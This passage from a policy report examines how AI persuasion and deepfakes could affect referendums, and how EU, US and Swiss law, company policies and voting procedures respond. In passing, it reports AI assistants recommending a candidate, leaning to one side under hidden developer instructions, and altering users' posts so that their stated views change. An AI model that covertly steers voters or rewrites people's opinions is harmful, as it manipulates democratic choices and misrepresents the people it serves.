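| Voting-advice tool that matches users with parties or candidates | Yes |
| Model that drafts slogans for a campaign to review and publish | No |
| Tool that checks the tone of campaign texts written by people | Usually exempt, because it only improves human work |
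| Recommendation system that shows political posts among others | No |
| General-purpose chatbot | Not if it has sufficient safeguards |

The list covers campaign chatbots and AI-targeted advertising well, but it leaves out AI-written advertising. A paragraph written by AI could therefore be covered when a chatbot sends it to a voter but not when a campaign prints it on a leaflet.

The last row matters most for popular votes but is the least clear. The draft gives two examples of a sufficient safeguard. A chatbot may reply that it cannot give voting advice, or it may provide only neutral facts, such as how to register and where to find the parties' websites. EPD concludes that a general-purpose chatbot without such a safeguard could count as a voting-advice tool, and asks the Commission to say so more plainly. An assistant that recommended a candidate to European voters, as Claude recommended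 Karen Bass to the Democrat in Los Angeles, would not fit either example.

Both examples suit elections better than referendums. Referendum voters mostly want to know what the proposal would do and what each side says about it, but the draft's list of neutral content includes neither. If regulators read the list strictly, a company might stop its assistant from explaining referendums at all, which would deprive voters of accurate explanations too. If they read it loosely, an assistant could lean to one side without falling under point 8(b), because nobody intended it to.

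A company that deliberately biased its assistant would have the required intention, but the Act judges a system's purpose largely by the provider's user instructions, advertising and technical documents, none of which would include a secret instruction to the assistant. The Act also bans deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm, though it is uncertain whether a changed vote would count as significant harm.

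### What the high-risk duties require, and when

The provider of a high-risk system has to assess and reduce its risks, document how it works, keep logs, make human oversight possible and register it in an EU database. For the systems in point 8(b), the provider carries out the assessment without an outside inspector. High-risk status does not limit how persuasive a system may be.

A campaign can become the provider without building a model. A committee that instructs a general-purpose model to argue for a no vote gives it a new, high-risk purpose and so takes on the provider's duties. A large party can hire someone to do the paperwork, but a committee with two months to fight a single referendum may give up the chatbot, or use it without complying in the hope that nobody checks before the vote.

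Compliance with these duties cannot be checked yet because they have not begun. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The European Parliament approved the delay on 16 June as part of a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for listed systems such as those in point 8(b) now begin on 2 December 2027, so any European referendum before then will take place without them. The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

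### Labels for chatbots, images and text

The labelling duties in Article 50 of the Act already apply. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the material is artificial. Developers must mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a way that software can detect.

New systems had to comply from 2 August 2026, while those already on the market had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, says the extra four months applied only to the machine-readable marks, so the rules on chatbots and deepfakes got no extension.

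Most AI-written text does not need a visible label. Text on a matter of public interest needs one only if no person has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility for it. A campaign that reads its AI-written leaflets before printing them can therefore leave the label off. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Swissinfo that the labelling requirements are unlikely to apply to written texts. She was discussing a study in which AI models, asked to improve people's opinion posts, softened or reversed the views in them on subjects such as abortion and climate change. Readers who see an acquaintance's name on such a post have no reason to suspect that a model changed the argument.

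### Whether a label weakens persuasion

Labelling AI-written messages may do little for voters, because people may find labelled messages just as persuasive. The best direct test is *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), in which about 1,600 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy proposal. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 points on average. Most participants believed the label they saw, but the labels did not significantly change how far their opinions moved.

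The chatbot experiments also suggest that labelling an argument as AI-generated does not stop it from persuading people. Participants in the US presidential study knew they were talking with an AI, and some still changed their minds. An argument about the cost of a tax is no weaker because a machine wrote it. A label is more likely to reduce the effect of a fake recording, because the recording persuades only if people think the event happened.

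Kuckuk (2025), a presentation to Vermont legislators for the National Conference of State Legislatures, gives reasons for caution about labels on synthetic media in political advertising. It is unclear whether the labels work, their effects are small, and the wording matters. Labels may also hurt the campaigns that use them. If so, a law requiring labels could discourage honest campaigns from using synthetic media, while dishonest ones would leave the label off.

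A label that names the sponsor, such as "paid for by the Yes campaign", may weaken AI persuasion more than "generated by AI" because it gives voters a clearer reason for suspicion. In the experiment on economic misconceptions, ChatGPT persuaded people less when they perceived it as politically biased. The AI Act's chatbot label does not include the sponsor's name.

### American deepfake laws and ballot measures

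In the United States, states have passed most of the laws on synthetic media. By August 2026, 29 states had election deepfake laws in effect and courts had permanently blocked such laws in two others, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Most of these laws require a label. Minnesota and Texas prohibit political deepfakes for a set period before an election, and Maryland prohibits them all year. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a law firm's overview, notes that no federal law regulates the use of AI in political ads.

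Neither Axios' figures nor the total of 31 states in MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* separates laws that cover ballot measures from those that protect only candidates. Many of the laws target false depictions of candidates, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. The wording varies considerably between statutes, as the examples in the table show. The Arizona example comes from Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*, Michigan's from the Montana Legislature's *Statutes Governing the Use of AI in Elections and Campaigns* (2024), Utah's from the Wyoming Legislature's *Survey of deepfake and synthetic media legislation* (2024), and California's from a bill summary on LegiPlex. The Minnesota and Wisconsin examples come from Larkin's *Regulating Election Deepfakes* (2025), which compares 18 state laws.

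| State | What the law covers | Would it cover a deepfake about a ballot measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Deepfakes of candidates within 90 days of an election | Only if it shows a candidate |
| Michigan | Deceptive media intended to harm a candidate | Only if it is meant to harm a candidate |
| Minnesota | Deepfakes meant to injure a candidate or influence an election result | Possibly |
| Wisconsin | Synthetic audio or video intended to influence voting | Probably |
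| Utah | Synthetic media from campaign groups, including political issues committees | Yes |
| California (AB 2355) | Paid political advertisements made or substantially altered with AI, including those about ballot measures | Yes |

Six statutes are too few to estimate a national total, but they show that a state can be one of the 29 counted and still give voters no protection in a ballot campaign.

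Unlike a candidate, a ballot proposal has no face or voice to imitate, so a dishonest campaign would more likely use deepfakes to fake an endorsement, for example by showing a well-known fire chief who appears to oppose a tax. A law limited to candidates would not cover that video if the chief was not running for office. Even a law that covers ballot measures may define a deepfake as an imitation of a real person, as Colorado's does, and so would not cover a video of an invented nurse describing a collapsing hospital.

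Enforcement depends on someone going to court quickly. Fourteen of the 18 states that Larkin compared let a court order someone to stop distributing a deepfake. But New Hampshire allows only the candidate or election official shown in the deepfake to ask for such an order, and a deepfake about a ballot measure may show neither. Larkin found no apparent prosecutions under these laws in the 2024 elections.

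Older laws can punish some of the same conduct. Phone calls faking Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the January 2024 primary. Prosecutors charged the man responsible with 26 crimes, including voter suppression, and a federal regulator fined him $6 million, but only after the primary was over. A Wisconsin law dating from 1973 prohibits false representations about referendums as well as candidates, according to another survey by the Montana Legislature. Such laws may not survive in court, however. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law that made it a crime to spread deliberate or reckless falsehoods about a ballot question.

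### The rulings against California

California's strictest deepfake laws also failed in court. The dispute began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls posted a parody video in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire", according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. That September the state enacted AB 2839, which prohibited deceptive audio and video about candidates, officials and voting equipment, and let recipients sue for damages.

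In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839. Judge John Mendez applied strict scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. He accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes was a compelling interest. However, he found that the law punished fakes that harmed a candidate but not those that helped one, that it was vague, and that it gave candidates and broadcasters more freedom than ordinary speakers.

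In defending AB 2839, California compared deepfakes to fraud and defamation, which the First Amendment does not protect. Judge Mendez replied that fraud requires someone to have relied on the lie or suffered an injury, while AB 2839 required only a reasonable likelihood of harm. The defamation argument would be even harder to make in a ballot campaign, because a proposal has no reputation to damage.

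A second law, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. It might have worked faster than any other American rule. Judge Mendez struck it down on 5 August 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025), citing Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts. California appealed, and the appeal was still pending in March 2026, according to Cahill (2026), the law firm that represents Elon Musk's company X.

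Courts elsewhere have also been sceptical of such laws. A court struck down Hawaii's law on free-speech grounds. In September 2026 a federal judge in Montana ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking the state's new election deepfake law, as Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

California and Hawaii are trying laws that are not specific to elections. Part of California's AI Transparency Act, which requires disclosure of AI-generated images, took effect on 3 August 2026. In July, Hawaii prohibited deepfakes in advertisements without the consent of the person shown. Because neither law depends on a candidate being involved, both could apply to ballot campaigns, and courts may consider them less of a threat to political speech. Hawaii's law would give a real fire chief a claim if an advertisement used a deepfake of him without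 consent, but no one would have a claim over an invented nurse.

### The Swiss platform bill and the Internet Initiative

Switzerland has no comparable deepfake law and is still writing its first rules for large online services. In October 2025 the Federal Council published a draft law on communication platforms and search engines that at least a tenth of the population uses. It would require them to label advertising, explain how they select what users see, and give researchers access to some data.

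These provisions could make AI overviews easier to audit if the law applies to them. Hertweck, of AlgorithmWatch CH, told Swissinfo that the draft "does not explicitly cover the integration of generative AI". A court might treat an overview as part of the search engine that displays it. A separate product such as ChatGPT would be harder to fit into either category, even if more voters came to use it than some of the listed platforms. Hertweck also wants companies to acknowledge that overviews are their own content, which would make it harder for Google to present itself as a mere distributor of other people's pages.

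A popular initiative would close this gap by amending the constitution. The Internet-Initiative's *Zum Schutz der Grundrechte und der Demokratie im digitalen Raum* (2026) would add an Article 93a covering communication platforms, search engines, and providers that generate content with automated or AI-based systems. These companies would have to limit systemic risks of manipulation of democratic decisions, "namely" through disinformation or algorithmic amplification. They would also have to examine reports of violations free of charge, take countermeasures and publish an account of what they did.

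Article 93a has the widest coverage of any rule discussed here because it applies to AI assistants whether or not anyone has paid for their answers, but it is vague. "Manipulation" suggests intention, so parliament would have to decide whether the term covers an overview that accidentally leaves out one side's best argument. Parliament would also have to say who judges disinformation during a campaign in which the government has taken a side.

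The initiative will not help soon, because the committee has until 3 September 2027 to collect signatures, a vote could come years later, and parliament would still have to write a law. The referendum on new agreements with the European Union, due in 2027 or 2028, will probably come first. If the initiative reaches the ballot, voters may ask for explanations of it from Google or ChatGPT, services it is meant to regulate.

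### What AI companies forbid their customers to do

AI companies' own rules on political use differed considerably at the end of 2025. OpenAI prohibited political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic had also banned campaign material, but in September 2025 it narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and to the targeting of voters. Google prohibited deliberately misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes. A chatbot that argued accurately and openly for a yes vote would have broken OpenAI's rule but probably not Google's. Whether it broke Anthropic's would have depended on how the campaign chose the people it contacted.

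Company rules do well on two of the three tests. A company can close a customer's account within hours, and the First Amendment does not restrict private firms. But the companies' models do little to enforce the rules. In the experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, models from all three companies argued as instructed in all but one conversation. This does not prove a breach of policy, because the conversations were part of a study and not a campaign, but a model usually cannot distinguish between the two. The company therefore has to identify campaigns by monitoring its customers, and a campaign may use the model through a contractor whose account looks like that of any other business.

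A usage policy also binds only a company's customers, not the company itself. According to Swissinfo, Wachter's team found evidence that a developer instruction makes Grok, the model from Musk's company xAI, lean towards an anti-abortion position. No customer broke a rule in that case. A company can also rewrite its policy at any time, even during a referendum campaign. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2025.

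### Models that anyone can download

Rules that rely on the developer fail when a campaign uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer cannot see the conversations or close an account. Users can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and can often remove the hidden marks that the AI Act requires in its output. They can also train it to be more persuasive. In the *Science* study led by Hackenburg, such training made a small open model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, which was one of OpenAI's leading models at the time.

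The campaign's own duties still apply. A Yes committee that runs a downloaded model in the EU must tell voters that they are talking with a machine, and from December 2027 it will also have to meet the high-risk duties. Authorities can enforce these duties against a registered committee with an address and a bank account, but they would have to rely on the platforms to find and remove a foreign operation's thousand fake accounts.

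A campaign that downloads an open-weight model still has to persuade voters to talk to it. The Wisconsin group tried to do this by text message, with little success. The assistants and search engines that voters already use belong to a few identifiable companies, so a legal duty on those companies could work even if anyone can download an equally persuasive model.

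## Official information and voting procedure as safeguards

Rules for campaigns and AI companies work only if someone can identify who is responsible for a message. Governments can also give every voter reliable information or change the procedure that turns votes into a decision, neither of which restricts speech. These measures offer some protection even if nobody traces a message to its source.

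### The Swiss official booklet

Most Swiss voters use the official booklet that comes with their ballot papers. Its print run is 5.5 million copies, according to Swissinfo's *User guide for direct democracy undergoes revamp*. The ministry responsible for the subject supplies the content, and the Federal Chancellery edits the text and has overall responsibility for it.

Switzerland's federal act on political rights requires information from the government to be complete, objective, transparent and proportionate. The official booklet sent to voters also recommends how to vote, so it is not neutral despite these requirements.

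In Switzerland, the committee behind an initiative or an optional referendum supplies its own arguments. The government may amend or reject them if they are defamatory, blatantly false or too long, but not because it disagrees. In the Chancellerie fédérale's *Votation populaire 26 septembre 2021* (2021), an initiative to shift taxes from wages to capital gets a two-page summary, eight pages of detail and four pages of arguments, followed by the proposed text.

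The booklet therefore gives voters an opposing case even if nobody advertises one. But a mandatory referendum has no committee, so voters depend on the government to describe the other side's view. The 2023 vote on the minimum tax, which had a quiet and one-sided campaign, was a mandatory referendum.

Evaluators for the Geschäftsprüfungskommission des Nationalrates, an oversight committee of parliament's lower house, found that people, especially the young and the well educated, trust the booklet's explanations, although the text is not always easy to understand (*Behördenkommunikation vor Abstimmungen*, 2023). But ministries made little use of the Chancellery's binding drafting instructions, because they assumed the Chancellery would check the text for them. The second person to check the figures sometimes lacked the expertise to notice a mistake.

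The evaluators also examined four campaigns in which the media had criticised the government. An oversimplified chart in the booklet gave voters incorrect information about a film law, and a passage on tax deductions for children contained more argument than explanation. Before the vote on corporate liability, a minister told the public how many companies the initiative would affect, although according to the booklet nobody could determine that number. The evaluators concluded that the ministry's plans for that vote went beyond informing voters into campaigning.

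Voters who find the official text difficult have alternatives. easyvote's *Die Schweiz stimmt ab* (2026) is a booklet for young adults with a print run of 116,890. It covered the population cap in two pages, with three arguments for each side, and a neutrality committee checked it against the official material.

### How California's voter guide differs

In California, the attorney general, an elected politician, writes each measure's title and summary. The nonpartisan Legislative Analyst explains what the measure would do and cost. Supporters and opponents each write an argument and a rebuttal of the other side's.

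Californians can inspect the state voter guide for 20 days before it goes to print, and any voter can ask a court to correct a false or misleading statement. The Swiss constitution bars direct legal challenges to the government's voting booklet, so judges there can consider only whether voters were well enough informed overall, usually after the vote.

The California guide includes no voting recommendation from the state government, so it lacks the cue that many Swiss voters use. It also covers far more proposals at once, and few people are likely to read about all of them with equal care.

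### Citizens' initiative reviews in Oregon

A citizens' initiative review gives voters advice from people who belong to neither the government nor a campaign. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review* describes how organisers bring together about two dozen voters who reflect the makeup of the electorate. The panel studies one ballot measure for five days and writes a Citizens' Statement, which Oregon prints in the official pamphlet for every registered voter. A presentation published by OIDP, a network on participatory democracy, describes a four-day version with a one-page statement.

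One of the first reviews, in 2010, considered Measure 73, which proposed longer minimum sentences for repeat sex offenders and jail for repeat drunk drivers. Twenty-one of the 24 panellists opposed it. In an online experiment, researchers showed the Statement to only some voters. Roughly two thirds of those who had not seen it supported the measure, compared with about 40% of those who had. Reading the Statement also improved voters' knowledge and changed how they weighed the values involved.

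A gap of about 25 percentage points is as large as the strongest chatbot effects, but it shares their limitation that researchers made sure participants saw the material. A telephone survey also found a link between using the Statement and voting choices, though some of its results were mixed. If one voter in five had read the Statement and responded like the participants, the yes vote would have fallen by about 5 points. That low reach would help explain why the measure still passed with 57%.

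The evidence on knowledge is more consistent. According to Philanthropy Northwest's *Bright Spot in Oregon*, researchers found gains in 2010, 2012 and 2014. Gastil (2014) argues in *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues* that the Statement also gives busy voters a better cue than a party does, because they can follow the judgement of similar people who have studied the question.

A panel this small can mislead too. Even if the whole electorate would split evenly after the same five days, a panel would vote 15 to 9 or wider by chance about three times in ten. A 21 to 3 vote is much harder to explain by chance. Voters should therefore give more weight to the panel's reasons than to a narrow majority among its members.

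Cost is another obstacle. According to the Scholars Strategy Network, Oregon relies on private funding for each review, while a Massachusetts bill would have used public money. Reviewing all 14 of California's 2026 propositions would have taken about 340 people. A state could save money by reviewing only measures on which the parties take no position and few people campaign, since voters most need an independent cue on those.

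### Annulling a vote after the fact

If false information has already influenced a vote, a court may be able to annul the result. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court annulled a federal vote for the first time in 2019. The vote, held in February 2016, was on an initiative against the "marriage penalty", the extra tax that some couples pay because they are married.

The official booklet stated that about 80,000 two-income married couples paid this extra tax. In June 2018 the government corrected the number to 454,000. The original figure was an estimate based on 2001 data, but the booklet presented it as fact. According to Swissvotes, the newspaper NZZ reported that the government had updated its estimate to 140,000 before the vote but withheld the new figure to avoid unsettling voters.

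In *1C_338/2018* (2019), the Tribunal fédéral considered how serious the error was, how close the vote had been and how much harm an annulment would do. The initiative had won most cantons but lost the national vote with 50.8% against, so the outcome would have changed if about 27,500 people had switched sides. The error also made the reform seem to benefit a small group at high cost, because the government's cost estimate did not contain the same error. Newspapers, broadcasters and parties had all repeated the incorrect figure, and a chatbot restricted to the booklet, like BallotBot, would have done the same.

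The government argued that voters had mainly objected to the initiative's narrow definition of marriage. The court answered that nobody can determine which argument convinced each voter. It was enough that the error could have affected a close result.

Voters did not get to decide again after the annulment because the committee withdrew its initiative in February 2020, and the Bundesgericht accepted the withdrawal in *147 I 206* (2020). The initiative on the November 2026 ballot was a different one.

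The table compares this case with three in which the court let the result stand.

| Vote | Problem | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax reform, 2008 | Tax losses were ten times the official projection | Narrow yes | Stands (2011) |
| Marriage penalty, 2016 | Booklet gave 80,000 couples instead of 454,000 | 50.8% no | Annulled (2019) |
| Pension reform, 2022 | Booklet gave a funding need of 18.5 billion francs; later models gave 10 to 20 billion | 50.5% yes | Stands (2024) |
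| Electronic identity, 2025 | State-owned Swisscom gave 30,000 francs to a campaign committee | 50.39% yes | Stands (2026) |

In the Tribunal fédéral's *151 I 225* (2024), the judges treated the pension figure as an uncertain forecast and found the error too small to justify annulment. The reform had also taken effect, and shoppers were already paying its higher VAT. In the corporate tax case, companies had already made plans under the new law. Rejecting the marriage initiative had changed no law, so annulling that vote disrupted very little.

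Deception that produces a yes vote may therefore be harder to undo than deception that produces a no vote, unless someone discovers it quickly. Complaints about a known problem are normally due within three days. In the electronic identity case, the Bundesgericht did not consider the complaints about Swisscom's donation because they came too late (*Beschwerden verspätet*, 2026).

A clear result is also hard to challenge. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court ruled that the cantons' finance directors had intervened improperly in the 2018 vote on an initiative to reform the money system, but it did not annul the result, in which about three quarters of voters had rejected the initiative.

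### Whether a private campaign's falsehoods could be enough

The government, which made the errors in the booklets, has a legal duty to be objective, but private campaigners do not. *La démocratie directe face à la manipulation de l'information par des particuliers* (Lubishtani and Flattet, 2019) explains that the court accepts that false and exaggerated claims will occur in any campaign. It trusts opponents to answer them and voters to recognize them.

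A private falsehood could still invalidate a vote if it appeared so late that opponents could not rebut it and voters could not check it against a reliable source. It would also have to be beyond doubt that the falsehood could have decisively influenced the result. Lubishtani and Flattet wrote in 2019 that the court had never had to judge a vote with such a serious defect.

A convincing deepfake published two days before a close vote might meet both conditions. In Switzerland, though, most people vote by post, and many would already have returned their ballots. Early voting also means that a rebuttal published ten days before the vote would come too late for some of the people a fake had deceived.

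Covert persuasion through an AI assistant could meet the first condition much earlier in a campaign, because opponents cannot respond to conversations they do not see. Lubishtani and Flattet also argue that hiding one's identity can itself mislead voters, so a network of fake accounts might count as unlawful influence.

The second condition would be much harder to meet. To reverse a result as close as the one in 2016, a system that changed the votes of 2 in every 100 people it reached would have had to reach about 1.4 million of the 3.3 million people who voted. Complainants would need the company's records to show that it reached that many. If the assistant's claims were accurate but one-sided, complainants might have no false statement to object to.

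### Changing how votes take place

Procedural changes can make a vote harder to manipulate, but most of them also make it harder for citizens to bring a question.

| Change | Persuasion risk it reduces | Cost to citizens with a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral drafting of the question | A slanted title sways people who read nothing else | They lose control of the wording |
| Fewer questions per ballot | Obscure questions get little attention | They wait longer for a vote |
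| Longer notice | Opponents and journalists have too little time to respond | They need money and volunteers for longer |
| Higher signature threshold | A proposal qualifies with nobody ready to debate it | Small groups may have to give up |
| Turnout quorum | A small, mobilised minority decides for everyone | Opponents can defeat them by staying at home |
| Double majority | A slight national shift changes the constitution | A proposal with majority support can fail |

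Neutrally worded ballot questions are the safeguard that requires the least effort from citizens. Before the Brexit referendum, Britain's Electoral Commission tested the proposed question on voters. It found that asking only whether Britain should remain in the European Union could favour the remain side, and parliament changed the question to a choice between remaining and leaving.

American courts sometimes void measures that voters have approved. JURIST's *Kentucky Supreme Court strikes down victims’ rights amendment* (2019) reports that the judges unanimously struck down an amendment that 63% of voters had supported. The ballot had replaced the amendment's full text with a question about whether crime victims should have rights such as being treated "with dignity and respect". Kentucky voted again in 2020 with the full text on the ballot, and a similar majority approved the amendment,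 so the friendlier wording probably did not decide the first vote.

A limit on the number of questions would reduce choice fatigue more on long American ballots than on Swiss ones. Switzerland held 12 federal votes in 2026. A limit of two on each of the four voting Sundays would have delayed four of them until 2027 or later. The delay would be longer in years with a federal election, when the Swiss ordinance on political rights allows no vote in September.

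Longer notice helps opponents to organise but does not stop a campaign from saving its messages for the last few days. Publishing the official explanations earlier could be more useful. In Switzerland they now appear online at least six weeks before a vote, and ballot papers arrive three to four weeks before it, according to International IDEA's *What should be included in the referendum question?*. With more time, journalists could find errors in the explanations, and auditors could compare AI answers with them before voting began.

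Higher signature thresholds are a less targeted safeguard. Requiring 200,000 signatures for a Swiss initiative would exclude some groups that cannot run a campaign, but a wealthy organisation could pay more collectors. Raising the threshold for optional referendums would also weaken a check on parliament.

A turnout quorum makes a result valid only if enough people vote, so a campaign can benefit from keeping people at home. If the quorum is 50% and, of every 100 eligible voters, 35 plan to vote yes and 20 plan to vote no, opponents would have to persuade eight of the yes voters to vote no to win a majority. They could instead defeat the proposal by persuading six of their own supporters not to vote, which would reduce turnout to 49%.

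Keeping six people at home is probably easier, since they already oppose the proposal and don't have to do anything. Italy has a 50% quorum for referendums to repeal laws, and opponents there have openly encouraged abstention. In June 2025, five proposals on labour law and citizenship failed because turnout was only about 30%. Turnout in a typical Swiss vote would also fall just short of a 50% quorum.

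An approval quorum avoids much of this problem. It requires yes votes from a minimum share of all eligible voters, such as 25%, so opponents cannot defeat a proposal by staying at home. They could still discourage its supporters from voting, and a popular proposal could fail if turnout is low.

Constitutional changes in Switzerland need a majority of both voters and cantons, with no minimum turnout, while optional referendums need only a majority of voters. The double majority makes constitutional changes harder to pass, because a campaign that gains votes only in a few large cities will not win enough cantons. But it can also reduce the number of people opponents need to persuade. Uri has fewer than 30,000 eligible voters and Zurich more than 900,000, yet each has one cantonal vote. If the cantons are almost evenly divided, opponents may be able to block a change by persuading only a few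 hundred people in a small canton.
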